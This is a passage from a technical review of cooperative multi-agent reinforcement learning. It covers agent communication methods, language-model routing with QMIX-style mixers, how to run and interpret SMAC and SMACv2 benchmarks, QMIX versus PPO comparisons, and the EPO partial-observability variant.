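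MARC helped both VDN and QMIX learn faster and win more on the Colossus map, and QMIX with MARC came out ahead on 1o2r_vs_4r. On 3s_vs_5z, the messages sped up QMIX's learning but did little for VDN. Gains on standard SMAC maps are weak evidence that a team needs messages, since tuned QMIX averaged a win rate of about 95% on the harder ones without communication. Benchmarks designed so that agents hold facts their teammates need, such as HiComm and SMAC-Comm, are better tests of this.

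In the predator-prey task, four agents earn 20 points when at least two of them catch a prey, and lose 2, 3 or 4 points, depending on the version of the task, when one tries alone. At the two higher penalties, only MARC and CommNet, which both use messages, succeeded. In a similar task, the penalty alone made QMIX fail, and a richer mixer or a different loss could fix this. Messages can help with the same problem because they let an agent give the attack a higher utility only when its partner is in position. A gain from messages therefore does not prove that missing information was the original problem.

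Amoh and colleagues, whose bound on the cost of silence came up earlier, train messages to raise the receiver's estimated value. Their method, SeqComm-DFL, scores a message from agent i to agent j by

ΔQ_j(m_i) = max_a Q_j(o_j, m_i, a) − max_a Q_j(o_j, ∅, a)

where o_j is agent j's observation and ∅ is an empty message. The measure behaves oddly for single messages. Suppose attacking earns 10 in a good state and −2 in a bad one, both equally likely, and retreating always earns 1. Without a message the marine attacks and expects 4. The message "good" raises its best value to 10, a score of +6, though it would have attacked anyway. The message "bad" lowers its best value to 1, a score of −3, though it saves the marine 3 points by making it retreat.

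The score averages 1.5 over the two states, which is exactly what the messages are worth. But training on this score also rewards the encoder for sending "good" too often, and only training the value estimates on real rewards works against that.

The agents in SeqComm-DFL also act in turn. Those expected to help the team most by leading go first, and each later agent conditions on the messages of the agents before it. This can resolve ties and reduce relative overgeneralisation, but it needs a communication link fast enough for several exchanges within one time step.

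SeqComm-DFL's main reported results are rewards four to six times higher in a hospital simulation and a gain of 13 to 15 percentage points on SMAC. The hospital comparison is with OMD, a baseline without messages, and the rewards are negative, so the ratio means little. A later set of ten runs per method is more informative. OMD averaged −81.6, with three runs collapsing. SeqComm, an earlier method with sequential messages, averaged 21.0, and two versions of SeqComm-DFL averaged 25.5 and 29.3. Most of the gain over OMD therefore came from having messages, and the new training signal added less than SeqComm's spread of 10.3.

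On four SMAC maps SeqComm-DFL won 59% to 78% of fights, against 45% to 65% for SeqComm and 31% to 52% for OMD. That comparison left out QMIX. On SMACv2, which did include it, Amoh and colleagues ran their own methods for far fewer steps. These are the results for five Protoss units a side, over three runs:

| Method | Messages | Training steps | Win rate | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqComm-DFL | yes | 0.29 million | 0.3% | 7.2 |
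| SeqComm | yes | 0.29 million | 1.0% | 8.4 |
| OMD | no | 0.29 million | 1.3% | 8.5 |
| QMIX | no | 2.90 million | 26.0% | 16.1 |
| MAPPO | no | 3.05 million | 17.7% | 14.0 |

QMIX trained for ten times as long as SeqComm-DFL, so its lead is not a fair comparison, as Amoh's team acknowledges. The methods in the first three rows had equal training budgets, and the two with messages did no better than the one without. All three were still losing nearly every fight, so the runs are too short to show whether the messages would eventually help.

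### Lost messages and narrow channels

The methods described so far assume that every message arrives. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Krishnamachari, 2026) simulates a radio channel in which signals fade with distance and behind obstacles, and agents that transmit at the same time can interfere with each other. Messages that get through arrive before the next time step.

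In CLOVER, each agent's action has two parts, a move in the game and a choice to transmit or stay silent. The reward includes no penalty for transmitting. An agent learns when to transmit from how doing so affects later rewards, including the effect of blocking other messages. Because a transmission affects teammates only at the next step, IGM still holds for the combined action.

CLOVER also changes the mixer by giving it a record of which agents heard from which. The mixer passes the utilities along those links, with non-negative weights, before adding them up. The value of an agent's action can then count for more when a teammate has heard from that agent. Hu and Krishnamachari prove that their mixer can represent functions that a monotonic mixer without the record cannot. A plain QMIX mixer could also take the record as part of the state, but their experiments do not include this version.

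They trained each method for 4 million steps with five seeds. In their harder predator-prey task, four agents on a 10×10 grid look for a prey that does not move, and a lower number of steps is better:

| Team | Steps to finish |
|---|---|
| QMIX, no messages | 25.0 |
| QMIX+TarMAC | 43.0 |
| CLOVER's agents with QMIX's mixer | 21.4 |
| CLOVER | 19.7 |

With QMIX's mixer, CLOVER's agents take 3.6 fewer steps than QMIX without communication, and CLOVER's new mixer removes another 1.7, so about two thirds of the improvement comes from the agents and their messages. In a wood-cutting task with five agents, changing only the mixer raised the return from −10.1 to −8.6.

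Adding TarMAC, a message system designed for a reliable channel, to QMIX made the team much slower than having no messages at all. CLOVER's agents learned to transmit about 65% of the time in a three-agent version of the task, and finished about as quickly as a team that always transmitted. When the experimenters narrowed the channel, CLOVER learned only slightly more slowly, while TarMAC got much worse.

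Agents can also cope with limited bandwidth by sending smaller messages. Pina and colleagues compress messages with the discrete cosine transform. The sender converts the ten numbers into ten coefficients and transmits only some of them, and the receiver reconstructs an approximation. Win rates fell as compression increased, but the teams still learned, and VDN with compressed messages clearly beat VDN without communication on the Colossus map. The savings are unclear because Pina and colleagues describe 40% compression as leaving six numbers in one place and four in another. Their compressed messages always arrive, so the experiments test limited bandwidth but not message loss.

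In CommNet and similar designs, an agent's policy uses the same vector that the agent sends as a message, so shrinking the message also shrinks the policy network. A drop in score may then come more from the weaker network than from the narrower channel. Canesse and colleagues decouple message size from policy size in SLIM. Each agent keeps a large internal representation of its observation for choosing actions, and a separate module compresses this representation into a message. The receiver also stores all past messages and uses attention to pick out the relevant ones.

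The SLIM experiments used MAPPO rather than value factorisation, so the results are evidence about the channel design, not the mixer. The experiments covered seven values of the cap σ · k · d from 1 to 64, with four seeds each. At 64, SLIM needed 12.6 steps on the medium predator-prey task, compared with 14.1 for the best rival, CommFormer, 17.9 for TarMAC and 24.8 for CommNet. On the medium traffic-junction task, where cars that cannot see each other must avoid collisions, SLIM succeeded 97% of the time and CommNet 77%.

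As the bandwidth cap tightened, SLIM lost little performance, while most of the other methods fell sharply. SLIM's advantage comes only partly from separating message from policy, because its memory of past messages also helped in the two tasks used to test it, except at the lowest bandwidths in predator-prey. As Canesse and colleagues note, the cap does not account for delays, packet headers or lost messages.

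### Choosing which language models talk to each other

Some recent work uses value factorisation to decide who communicates, while the messages themselves are ordinary text. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Q-Mix*, apply it to teams of three language-model agents that answer questions in two or three rounds. The language models stay frozen. The learned part is a small network that gives each agent a utility for six communication modes:

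- work alone
- broadcast to everyone
- query one teammate
- collect everyone's answers
- pass the output to the next agent for checking
- debate with one partner

The three chosen modes determine which agents read whose output in that round, and QMIX's mixer combines the three utilities during training. The reward is the accuracy of the final answer minus a penalty for tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. With the reward weights used for the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the penalty for 10,000 tokens is 8% of the reward for a correct answer, and further tokens do not increase it.

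Jiang and colleagues trained one network per subject area on 15 example problems for 50 episodes. Across seven benchmarks in coding, reasoning and mathematics, Agent Q-Mix averaged 72.7% with GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 68.6% for AutoGen, the next best framework, and 48.7% for a single model. On a set of 70 reasoning questions, it used 112,000 tokens, while other multi-agent methods used 471,000 to 2.7 million. When one of the three agents gave wrong answers on purpose, accuracy on those questions fell from 92.9% to 90.0%, or two fewer correct answers.

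These results are weak evidence about QMIX itself. Fifty episodes of at most three rounds contain at most 150 joint actions, fewer than the 6³ = 216 available in each round. The ablations varied the number of agents, training examples, reward weights and rounds, but never replaced the mixer with a plain sum or with independent learners. The prompts, the roles and the menu of modes may account for much of the gain.

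*Learning Who Talks to Whom* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea with a method called ACTS. Each agent chooses a mode, such as sending, receiving or staying out, and an attention module that uses the agents' roles picks the partners. As in CLOVER, the mixer takes the communication links as input. It gives each agent's utility a non-negative weight that depends on the state and on that agent's links. On nine benchmarks with GPT-OSS-120B, ACTS averaged 75.0% against 71.8% for Agent Q-Mix and used 15% fewer tokens. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it averaged 69.4% against 63.2% and used 14% fewer tokens.

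The attention module reads every agent's hidden state before any agent picks a mode. This is harmless when the agents run on one server, but it is not the decentralised execution that a marine requires.

On the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, the baseline of GPT-OSS-120B working alone scored 20.0% in the tests by Jiang and colleagues and 86.7% in those by Li and colleagues. Agent Q-Mix solved 12 more problems than the single model in the first paper and one more in the second. The single model's setup evidently matters more on this test than the choice of which agents communicate.

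### Four failures and a check for each

A receiver may ignore its messages even when they look meaningful. In a predator-prey task, Hu and Krishnamachari found that messages sent on finding the prey resembled each other far more than other messages did. This shows that the senders encode the event, but not that anyone responds to it. To look for a response, they traced an episode in which one agent found the prey and broadcast a message, and a teammate that could not see the prey turned round at the next step. They also compared returns, which were −1.1 with communication and −2.6 without it.

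A builder can run a similar check on any trained team by replacing each message with one sent at the same time step in a different episode. If the receivers' actions stay the same, the receivers are ignoring the channel. Messages from other episodes are usually a better test than zeros, because a network that has never received zeros may react to them only because they are unfamiliar.

Amoh and colleagues try to keep the value estimate from ignoring messages by adding a training penalty whenever the estimate is nearly the same with the real message and with an empty one. The penalty applies even when the message is irrelevant, and then it forces an error into one of the two estimates. A nonzero response to messages after such training therefore doesn't prove that they help, and the builder should also check that the return falls when the messages are swapped.

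A team can score perfectly while its channel carries redundant messages, as the sensors that both reported to sensor 1 did. Silencing one sender–receiver pair at a time and measuring the return tests for this, but groups of pairs need to be silenced too, because two redundant channels each look unnecessary while the other is open. Raising the penalty on messages until the return starts to fall gives a rough idea of how much traffic the team needs. If random cuts do as little harm as a learned rule that cuts the same number of messages, the rule has not identified which messages matter.

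A team trained on a reliable link may come to depend on it and wait for a signal that never comes, like the NDQ agents in the hallway. The builder should test the trained team in fights where each message is lost with a probability of, say, 10%, 30% or 50%, and in others where messages arrive one step late. If the team fails, the builder should retrain it with those faults present and then compare it with a team that never communicates. Without a run of plain QMIX, which sends no messages, QMIX+TarMAC on the simulated radio channel would have looked like a working communication system.

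A gain from adding messages may come from the larger network, since messages usually bring an encoder, attention layers and extra losses, any of which might help on its own. Amoh and colleagues gave their hospital teams identical agent networks apart from the communication module, and attribute the whole difference to communication. But the module itself adds parameters and training signals. A fairer control keeps the module but sends each agent's message back to that agent instead of to its teammates, and is trained from scratch with the same settings. The control network then has the same size and losses but receives no information from other agents, so any lead the communicating team keeps over it must come from the information its agents share.

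## Running the original StarCraft benchmark and reading its scores

Many of the scores in the earlier sections come from SMAC. Two research groups each tuned QMIX and reported win rates of 9% and 84% on the same SMAC scenario. To interpret such scores, readers need to know what the benchmark measures and how each group ran it.

### The rules of a fight

SMAC runs the StarCraft II game and gives every allied unit its own learning agent. The game's scripted AI, set to level 7 ("very difficult"), controls the enemy army and orders its units to attack at the start. A fight ends when one army is dead or the time limit expires, which counts as a defeat. Idle units normally shoot back when attacked, but Samvelyan and colleagues switched this off for the allied units, so every shot they fire comes from an agent's decision.

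Most scenario names list the two armies, so 3s_vs_5z is three Stalkers against five Zealots. The armies are identical in some of the 14 scenarios, and in others the enemy has extra units. A few scenarios need one particular tactic. In corridor, six Zealots must block a narrow passage so that 24 Zerglings cannot surround them.

Agents have a sight range of nine but a shooting range of six, so they have to learn to approach enemies before they can fire. The mask of legal actions allows an attack only if the target is in range. Medivacs, the healing units, target teammates instead of enemies. The number of actions ranges from 7 against a single enemy to 70 against 64 Zerglings. The learner should apply the mask when it computes the temporal-difference target as well as when it acts, because otherwise the target may include the value of an impossible attack.

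SMAC has options to show each agent the last actions of visible teammates and the surrounding terrain, but Samvelyan and colleagues left both out of their own experiments. Seeing teammates' last actions gives agents an easy way to communicate implicitly, so papers that differ in this setting are testing different tasks.

The default reward gives one point for each hit point of damage, 10 for each kill and 200 for a win, scaled so that the maximum return is about 20. In 3s_vs_5z, the maximum is 1,000 points, including 750 for damage, and SMAC divides the total by 50. If the Stalkers kill four Zealots and take half the health of the fifth before dying, they score 675 + 40 = 715 points, or 14.3 after scaling, despite losing. A team can therefore have a high return and a win rate of zero, which is why the benchmark's main measure is the win rate. An optional sparse reward gives only +1 for a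 win and −1 for a loss.

### Focus fire and kiting

Two tactics explain much of the difference between weak and strong teams. One is focus fire, in which units shoot one enemy together until it dies, then move to the next. Suppose five marines each deal 1 point of damage per volley to six enemies with 5 health each, and all five marines survive. If they focus, one enemy dies per volley, and the enemies fire 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 shots. If each marine shoots its own target, no enemy dies until the fifth volley, and the enemies fire 6 × 5 + 1 = 31 shots. The marines deal the same damage either way but receive about a third less when they focus.

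In 3s_vs_5z, three Stalkers fight five Zealots. According to Samvelyan and colleagues, the Stalkers can win only by kiting, which means alternately shooting and retreating. This works because Zealots have to be next to their target to attack, while Stalkers can fire from a distance and walk away as their weapons reload. The agents have to learn the tactic from a reward for winning that arrives only at the end of a long chase.

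### The first results

In 2019, Samvelyan and colleagues compared QMIX with VDN, independent Q-learning and COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients). COMA trains a policy for each agent, using a central value network to compare the agent's action with its alternatives while its teammates' actions stay fixed. The researchers also tested a script that ignores the limits on sight and sends the whole team to attack the closest enemy until it dies. The table gives test win rates in per cent.

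| Scenario | Group | Independent Q-learning | COMA | VDN | QMIX | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | easy | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2s3z | easy | 75 | 43 | 97 | 99 | 90 |
| 3s5z | easy | 10 | 1 | 84 | 97 | 42 |
| 1c3s5z | easy | 21 | 31 | 91 | 97 | 81 |
| 10m_vs_11m | easy | 34 | 7 | 97 | 97 | 12 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | hard | 7 | 0 | 21 | 58 | 0 |
| bane_vs_bane | hard | 99 | 64 | 94 | 85 | 43 |
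| 5m_vs_6m | hard | 49 | 1 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 3s_vs_5z | hard | 45 | 0 | 91 | 87 | 0 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | super hard | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 6h_vs_8z | super hard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 27m_vs_30m | super hard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| MMM2 | super hard | 0 | 0 | 1 | 69 | 0 |
| corridor | super hard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Averaged over the 14 scenarios, QMIX won 65% of its fights, VDN 53%, independent Q-learning 31%, the script 19% and COMA 18%. Three scenarios (2c_vs_64zg, 27m_vs_30m and MMM2) account for more than 90% of QMIX's lead over VDN. The second column groups the scenarios by these results rather than by a separate measure of difficulty, so "super hard" means that the methods of 2019 did badly.

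QTRAN appears only in a smaller test on three of the easiest scenarios. It did badly on 3s5z and took far longer than VDN and QMIX to reach their level on 2s3z. Because it barely beat independent Q-learning, Rashid and colleagues did not run it on the other scenarios.

The scores are also somewhat too high for every method, because each score is the highest median from about 25 tests over the last 250,000 training steps. Each test has only 32 fights, so a team that truly wins half its fights will typically score about 9 points too high or too low. If five runs all stayed at a true win rate of 50%, the highest of their 25 medians would average about 59%. This does not change the order of the methods where the gaps are large, but VDN's four-point lead on 3s_vs_5z means little.

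Samvelyan and colleagues concluded from COMA's failure that value-based learning from stored data needs fewer samples than policy-gradient learning from fresh data. To check whether COMA had just been given a worse network, Rashid and colleagues rebuilt its value network to resemble QMIX's, and performance hardly changed. But the comparison covered only one policy-gradient method, and a different one soon did much better.

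### PPO without a mixer

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Independent PPO (IPPO) applies it to each agent separately and estimates value from that agent's own observations. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) differs only in that its value estimate also uses global information during training. Neither IPPO nor MAPPO has a mixer or needs IGM.

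The limit works through a clipped objective. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and let A be the action's advantage, which measures how much better it turned out than expected. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where ε here is the clipping range, unrelated to exploration. With ε = 0.2, an action that had probability 0.30 and turned out well gains nothing more from the objective once its probability reaches 0.36. In a team, this also keeps each agent's teammates from changing abruptly, which might reduce the moving-target problem of independent learning.

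Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, found that IPPO beat QMIX on three of the super-hard scenarios. After 10 million steps, IPPO won 80% of fights on corridor, 60% on 6h_vs_8z and 90% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. When they removed clipping, IPPO did poorly on all six scenarios they tested. Lowering the learning rate did not make up for the lack of clipping, so clipping does more than slow learning.

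Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, ran IPPO, MAPPO and QMIX on 23 scenarios with six seeds each, for up to 10 million steps. They gave QMIX a hyperparameter search as large as the one for PPO. IPPO and MAPPO did at least as well as QMIX on most scenarios. IPPO and MAPPO also had similar scores, except on 27m_vs_30m, where MAPPO's win rate was 94% and IPPO's was 70%.

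The two papers disagree about global information. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that a value estimate based on the full state made PPO substantially worse on hard scenarios. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because the state that SMAC supplies lacks facts specific to each agent, such as its identity, its legal actions and its distance to other units. MAPPO did worse on the harder scenarios with that state alone, but did well once they added each agent's own observation. They also found that replacing a dead agent's input with zeros and the agent's identity made the value estimate more accurate.

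### QMIX catches up

The settings that Hu and colleagues found for QMIX, such as the Adam optimiser and multi-step targets, also changed the comparison. The next table gives median win rates, in per cent, on the eight hard and super-hard scenarios for which every column has a score. The first column repeats the 2019 results. The PPO columns and the QMIX column headed "PPO study" come from Yu and colleagues. The columns headed "common settings" come from Hu and colleagues, who used almost the same configuration on every scenario.

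| Scenario | QMIX, 2019 | QMIX, PPO study | QMIX, common settings | VDN, common settings | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2c_vs_64zg | 58 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 70 | 76 | 90 | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 2 | 83 | 75 | 43 | 83 | 84 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 3 | 9 | 84 | 87 | 84 | 88 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 49 | 39 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 94 |
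| MMM2 | 69 | 88 | 100 | 96 | 87 | 91 |
| corridor | 1 | 84 | 100 | 98 | 98 | 100 |
| Average | 42 | 71 | 94 | 89 | 88 | 93 |

QMIX's average more than doubled from the first column to the third, though the kind of mixer stayed the same. QMIX reached 100% on 11 of SMAC's 14 scenarios when its settings were tuned separately for each one. In 2022, *SMACv2* described MAPPO and QMIX as the state of the art on the benchmark.

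The overall averages that Hu and colleagues report appear to include a predator-prey task. Over the nine StarCraft scenarios alone, their scores average 94.3% for QMIX, 91.9% for QPLEX and 90.4% for VDN, the same order as in the overall averages.

### Does factorisation help?

IPPO averages 88% on these eight scenarios without a mixer or access to the true state, which suggests that factorisation may add little. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues drew roughly this conclusion and urged more work on independent learning. They also questioned whether relative overgeneralisation matters in practice, since it did not stop independent learners in SMAC. They suspect that fights let agents replace a difficult simultaneous choice with a sequence of easier ones. But their own IPPO agents suffered from relative overgeneralisation in a hunting task that penalised failed coordination, so the conclusion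 applies to SMAC and not to every cooperative task.

The other reading, that the early comparisons were badly tuned, has strong support. Even when Yu and colleagues gave the methods searches of equal size, QMIX reached only 9% on 6h_vs_8z, where Hu and colleagues got 84%. Searches of equal size can still favour one method if they leave out the settings that matter most for the other. Yu and colleagues mention the learning rate, the target network's update rate and the network architecture among the settings they searched for QMIX, while a longer exploration schedule alone had raised Hu and colleagues' result on that scenario by 38 points.

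The scores show that neither well-tuned QMIX nor well-tuned PPO has a clear advantage on SMAC, but they do not show how much the mixer contributes. IPPO and QMIX differ in their learning rule, use of old data, networks and factorisation, so a tie between them cannot isolate the effect of any one of these. Comparing independent Q-learning with VDN and QMIX under the same modern settings would be cleaner, but Hu and colleagues did not include independent Q-learning. Its low scores from 2019 may therefore be due as much to old settings as to the missing mixer.

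Results outside StarCraft are mixed. In three simple movement and signalling tasks, Yu and colleagues found MAPPO and QMIX about equal. In Hanabi, MAPPO and VDN were almost level with two players, at 23.9 and 23.8 points out of 25, but with five players MAPPO led 23.0 to 21.3. In six football drills, MAPPO scored in 66% to 95% of attempts and QMIX in 3% to 16%. Every football agent observes the full state, so missing information cannot explain the gap. Given how much QMIX's StarCraft scores rose with tuning, its settings may also explain part of the football gap.

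### Making a comparison fair

Scores should be compared on the same task. Blizzard's patches change the strength of units, so the game version should be reported with the results, as Schroeder de Witt and colleagues do (version 4.6). Samvelyan and colleagues ask users to leave the map files, enemy difficulty and time limits unchanged. By that rule, NDQ's fights are a different benchmark, because they use a shorter sight range and an easier enemy. The observation settings and the reward should also match.

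Yu and colleagues also scored MAPPO at the smaller step counts for which a competing method had published results. Its win rate was 52% on MMM2, compared with 91% with more steps, and 72% on 3s5z, compared with 97%. Comparing scores taken at different step counts can therefore reverse the ranking of two methods. A curve of win rate against steps shows more than any single score.

Each method needs a search of similar size over the settings that matter for it, run on scenarios that do not count towards the final score. This takes a lot of compute. A full search over the values Hu and colleagues list for Q-learning would cover 576 combinations. Checking a baseline against its best published result also helps. If QMIX scores 9% on 6h_vs_8z, something is probably wrong with the baseline.

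A win rate from 32 fights moves in steps of 3.1 points, which is why 96.9% (31 wins) appears so often in the tables. Running more test fights after training takes little compute, and with 1,000 of them, the typical error at a true win rate of 50% falls from about 9 points to 1.6. Extra fights do not reduce the differences between training runs, which only more seeds can measure. MAPPO's median of 84% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z came with a standard deviation of 34 points over six seeds. A single run that lost nearly every fight would be enough to produce that spread without showing up in the median.

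Gorsane and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, surveyed how 75 papers from 2016 to 2022 evaluated their methods. They combined the results with advice from single-agent research into a standard protocol that covers seeds, interquartile means and confidence intervals. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, so a few extreme runs have less influence. A common way to compute a confidence interval is the bootstrap, which resamples the runs with replacement thousands of times, recomputes the statistic each time, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

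On SMAC, the interquartile mean can discard the scenarios that separate two methods. Across all 14 scenarios, the median scores from the PPO study average 95.7% for MAPPO and 81.5% for QMIX, a gap of 14 points. Dropping each method's three lowest and three highest scores leaves averages of 97.3% and 90.2%, a gap of 7 points, because QMIX's failures on 6h_vs_8z and 27m_vs_30m no longer count. A fair report gives the score on every scenario next to any overall figure.

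In the original SMAC settings, QMIX trains on 32 stored episodes after each new one, so it uses each episode about 32 times on average. MAPPO goes through each batch 5 to 15 times and then discards it. The number of samples matters most when the simulator is slow or the data come from real robots. If simulation is fast, total training time may matter more, and a method that needs more samples can still finish first. Samvelyan and colleagues report 8 to 16 hours per run on one GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. Running one method with five seeds on all 14 scenarios therefore takes 560 to 1,120 hours, or 23 to 47 days on a single card, before any tuning.

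### SMAX

Those running times are the main reason to use SMAX, a SMAC-like environment that *JaxMARL* (2023) introduced. JAX is a Python library that compiles numerical programs to run on graphics cards, and JaxMARL provides environments and learning algorithms written in it. When the fights and the networks run on the same card, thousands of fights can run in parallel without the StarCraft II program.

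The speed figures in *JaxMARL* measure environment steps with random actions and exclude the time networks take to choose actions and learn. The saving on a full training run therefore depends on how much of the run's time the original simulator took. The saving is largest for experiments that need many seeds or wide searches, which researchers tend to skip on SMAC.

SMAX is a new simulator with its own movement, combat and enemy behaviour, unlike those in SMAC, so a method's win rate in one is weak evidence of its win rate in the other, even on scenarios with the same names. Methods can still be compared within SMAX if all of them are run there. Before applying a conclusion to SMAC, a builder should train at least two of the methods in both environments and check that their order stays the same on matching scenarios. If the order changes, the differences between the simulators affect the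 results more than the choice of method does.

### Recent comparisons

The two families still often appear in separate studies. Zhou, Zhang and Fan propose a new exploration method for factored Q-learning in *AIR* (2024) and write that value-based methods achieve superior performance on popular benchmarks. They cite four papers from 2017 to 2020, which predate the large PPO comparisons. Baisero and colleagues (2026) compared factored methods with one another in their tests of QFIX on SMACv2.

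In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmark tasks need memory and coordination. They trained only IPPO and MAPPO, on 37 scenarios that include SMAX versions of SMAC maps. Agents with memory reliably beat agents without it in only 43% of the scenarios. A high win rate on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method handles partial observability, whichever family the method belongs to.

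Amoh and colleagues' SMACv2 runs included both families, and QMIX outperformed MAPPO. But they ran only three seeds on one setting for about three million steps, far fewer than the 10 million that Yu and colleagues allowed, so the result does not show that QMIX is now better.

For a new task, IPPO is the most informative low-compute control because it uses neither QMIX's mixer nor the central state. If tuned IPPO matches tuned QMIX, the builder has no evidence that factorisation helps on that task and can choose between them on training time and stability. If QMIX clearly outperforms IPPO, the next run is independent Q-learning with QMIX's settings, which tests whether the lead comes from the mixer or from learning on stored data.

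## Choosing tests in which teammates hold needed information

Tuned QMIX and PPO teams win nearly every fight on most SMAC scenarios. Those scores show that the agents cope with limited sight only if agents that ignored their observations would lose. Ellis, Cook and colleagues tested this in *SMACv2* by training agents that see nothing.

### Winning without looking

If a fight always starts the same way, and the same joint actions always have the same results, a team can find one good sequence of joint actions and replay it. Some optimal joint policy is then open-loop, meaning that it depends only on the time step and each agent's identity, whereas a closed-loop policy reacts to observations. SMAC's maps have fixed armies and starting positions, so they might be close to this case.

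Ellis and colleagues trained open-loop and closed-loop versions of MAPPO. The open-loop agents received only the time step and their identity, while the closed-loop agents also received SMAC's usual observations. Both versions could use the true state during training. On the maps that open-loop MAPPO did not fully solve, they also trained both versions of QMIX, using the settings from Hu and colleagues' tuning study.

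On bane_vs_bane, 2s3z, 3s5z and 1c3s5z, the open-loop MAPPO agents did as well as the closed-loop agents, which could see. On 27m_vs_30m and 8m_vs_9m, they did much worse than the closed-loop agents but still had high win rates. Open-loop QMIX also did well on MMM2 and 2c_vs_64zg. The open-loop approach failed completely on only four maps: 5m_vs_6m, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, 6h_vs_8z and corridor.

Open-loop successes are stronger evidence than failures. If an open-loop team wins, agents can win that map without observations, so they do not need to share them. If the team fails, training may have missed a good action sequence. Open-loop MAPPO learned nothing on 2c_vs_64zg, although open-loop QMIX did well there. Even if agents do need observations on the four remaining maps, each agent's own may be enough.

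Ellis and colleagues also measured how much QMIX's team value, Q_tot, depends on the observations. They hid every feature of the state and the observations and trained a new network to predict the Q_tot of trained QMIX teams from the time step. For most of an episode, the network's error was 5% to 10% of the average team value, with a peak of about 15%. The error was not much lower when the network could see everything.

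This second experiment is less convincing because the time step can predict Q_tot well even if the best action depends on the observations. Q_tot is mostly the reward still to come, which shrinks as a fight goes on. Suppose the team value is 10 and shooting the wrong enemy lowers it by 0.2. A prediction that is off by 0.5 has an error of only 5%, but it is too coarse to show which enemy to shoot.

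### What a teammate has to know

Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful when one agent observes something that matters for a teammate's present or future actions, and the teammate neither knows it nor can infer it from its own observations. Hidden facts that affect no decision don't count, and neither do facts that no agent ever sees, since no message could supply them.

The sensor task meets this definition because sensor 3 sees whether target 2 is present and sensor 1 needs that information. SMAC mostly does not meet it, because its agents see further than they can shoot, so a marine can walk towards any enemy it sees and attack without help from a teammate. The two armies also start close together, so finding the enemy is easy. A marine's own observation therefore contains most of the information it needs.

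A task can meet the definition without requiring messages, as the two-agent hallway does. To establish that agents do worse without communicating, a test must also show that having the missing fact clearly raises the best achievable return.

### SMACv2: random armies and starting positions

SMACv2 changes the fight every time, so replaying a fixed sequence of actions is useless. Each scenario uses one of StarCraft's three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), and the game draws each unit from three of that race's types with fixed probabilities. Five agents therefore have up to 3⁵ = 243 possible assignments of unit types. The enemy army has the same types, plus some extra units in the harder scenarios.

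Starting positions are also random. In one layout, allies appear at random places on one side of the map and enemies at the mirror-image places. In the second, allies start in the centre with enemies along the four diagonals. The benchmark also replaces SMAC's uniform sight and attack ranges with each unit type's real ones, except that no attack range is shorter than 2. There are 15 scenarios, five for each race: 5 against 5, 10 against 10, 20 against 20, 10 against 11, and 20 against 23.

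Ellis and colleagues trained each method for 10 million steps with three seeds. The open-loop MAPPO agents did not learn a good policy on any map. The other methods won roughly half their fights when the armies were equal and very few when they were unequal, especially at 20 against 23. QMIX generally did better than MAPPO. It led by a wide margin on two Protoss maps (20 against 20 and 10 against 11), but on most others it learned faster and finished close to MAPPO. MAPPO was still improving on several large maps when training stopped, so a longer run might have changed the order. IPPO matched MAPPO almost exactly, so the central state added little. QPLEX did worse than QMIX on several maps, mainly those with 20 units a side, which fits its low win rate in Baisero and colleagues' later runs.

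The prediction experiment supports the same conclusion as the open-loop failures. Hiding every feature raised the prediction error by at most 7% of the average team value on the original maps, and by at least 12% on the SMACv2 maps tested, which all had five units a side. Enemy health was the most useful single feature throughout a fight.

SMACv2 therefore tests whether agents use their own observations. But an agent that needs its own observations may not need to know what its teammates see, and randomising the armies does not distinguish these two needs.

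### EPO: hiding enemies from all but one agent

The extended partial observability challenge, EPO, is a variant of SMACv2 that Ellis and colleagues designed to create this need. It changes the rules in three places:

1. The first agent to see an enemy can see it as normal from then on. If several agents spot it at the same step, the game picks one at random.
2. The game then makes one random draw for each teammate. With probability p, the teammate can see that enemy whenever it is within sight range. Otherwise the enemy stays invisible to that teammate for the rest of the fight, even at close range.
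3. Agents no longer receive the mask of legal actions. An agent can order an attack on an enemy that is out of range, and it then does nothing for that step.

Six agents fight five enemies, on one map per race. Ellis and colleagues recommend p = 0, where exactly one agent can see each enemy, so at least one agent sees no enemies. If the agent that first spotted an enemy dies, no other agent can see that enemy.

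QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some maps with p = 1, where every agent sees all enemies within range, but struggled to reach even modest win rates with p = 0. Win rates generally fell less for QMIX than for MAPPO. Ellis and colleagues suggest that QMIX may make better use of the true state during training.

Results at p = 0.5 were about as poor as at p = 0, even though an average of 3.5 of the six agents could see any given enemy. The chance that all six could see it was only 1 in 32, so the agents still rarely had the same targets to choose from.

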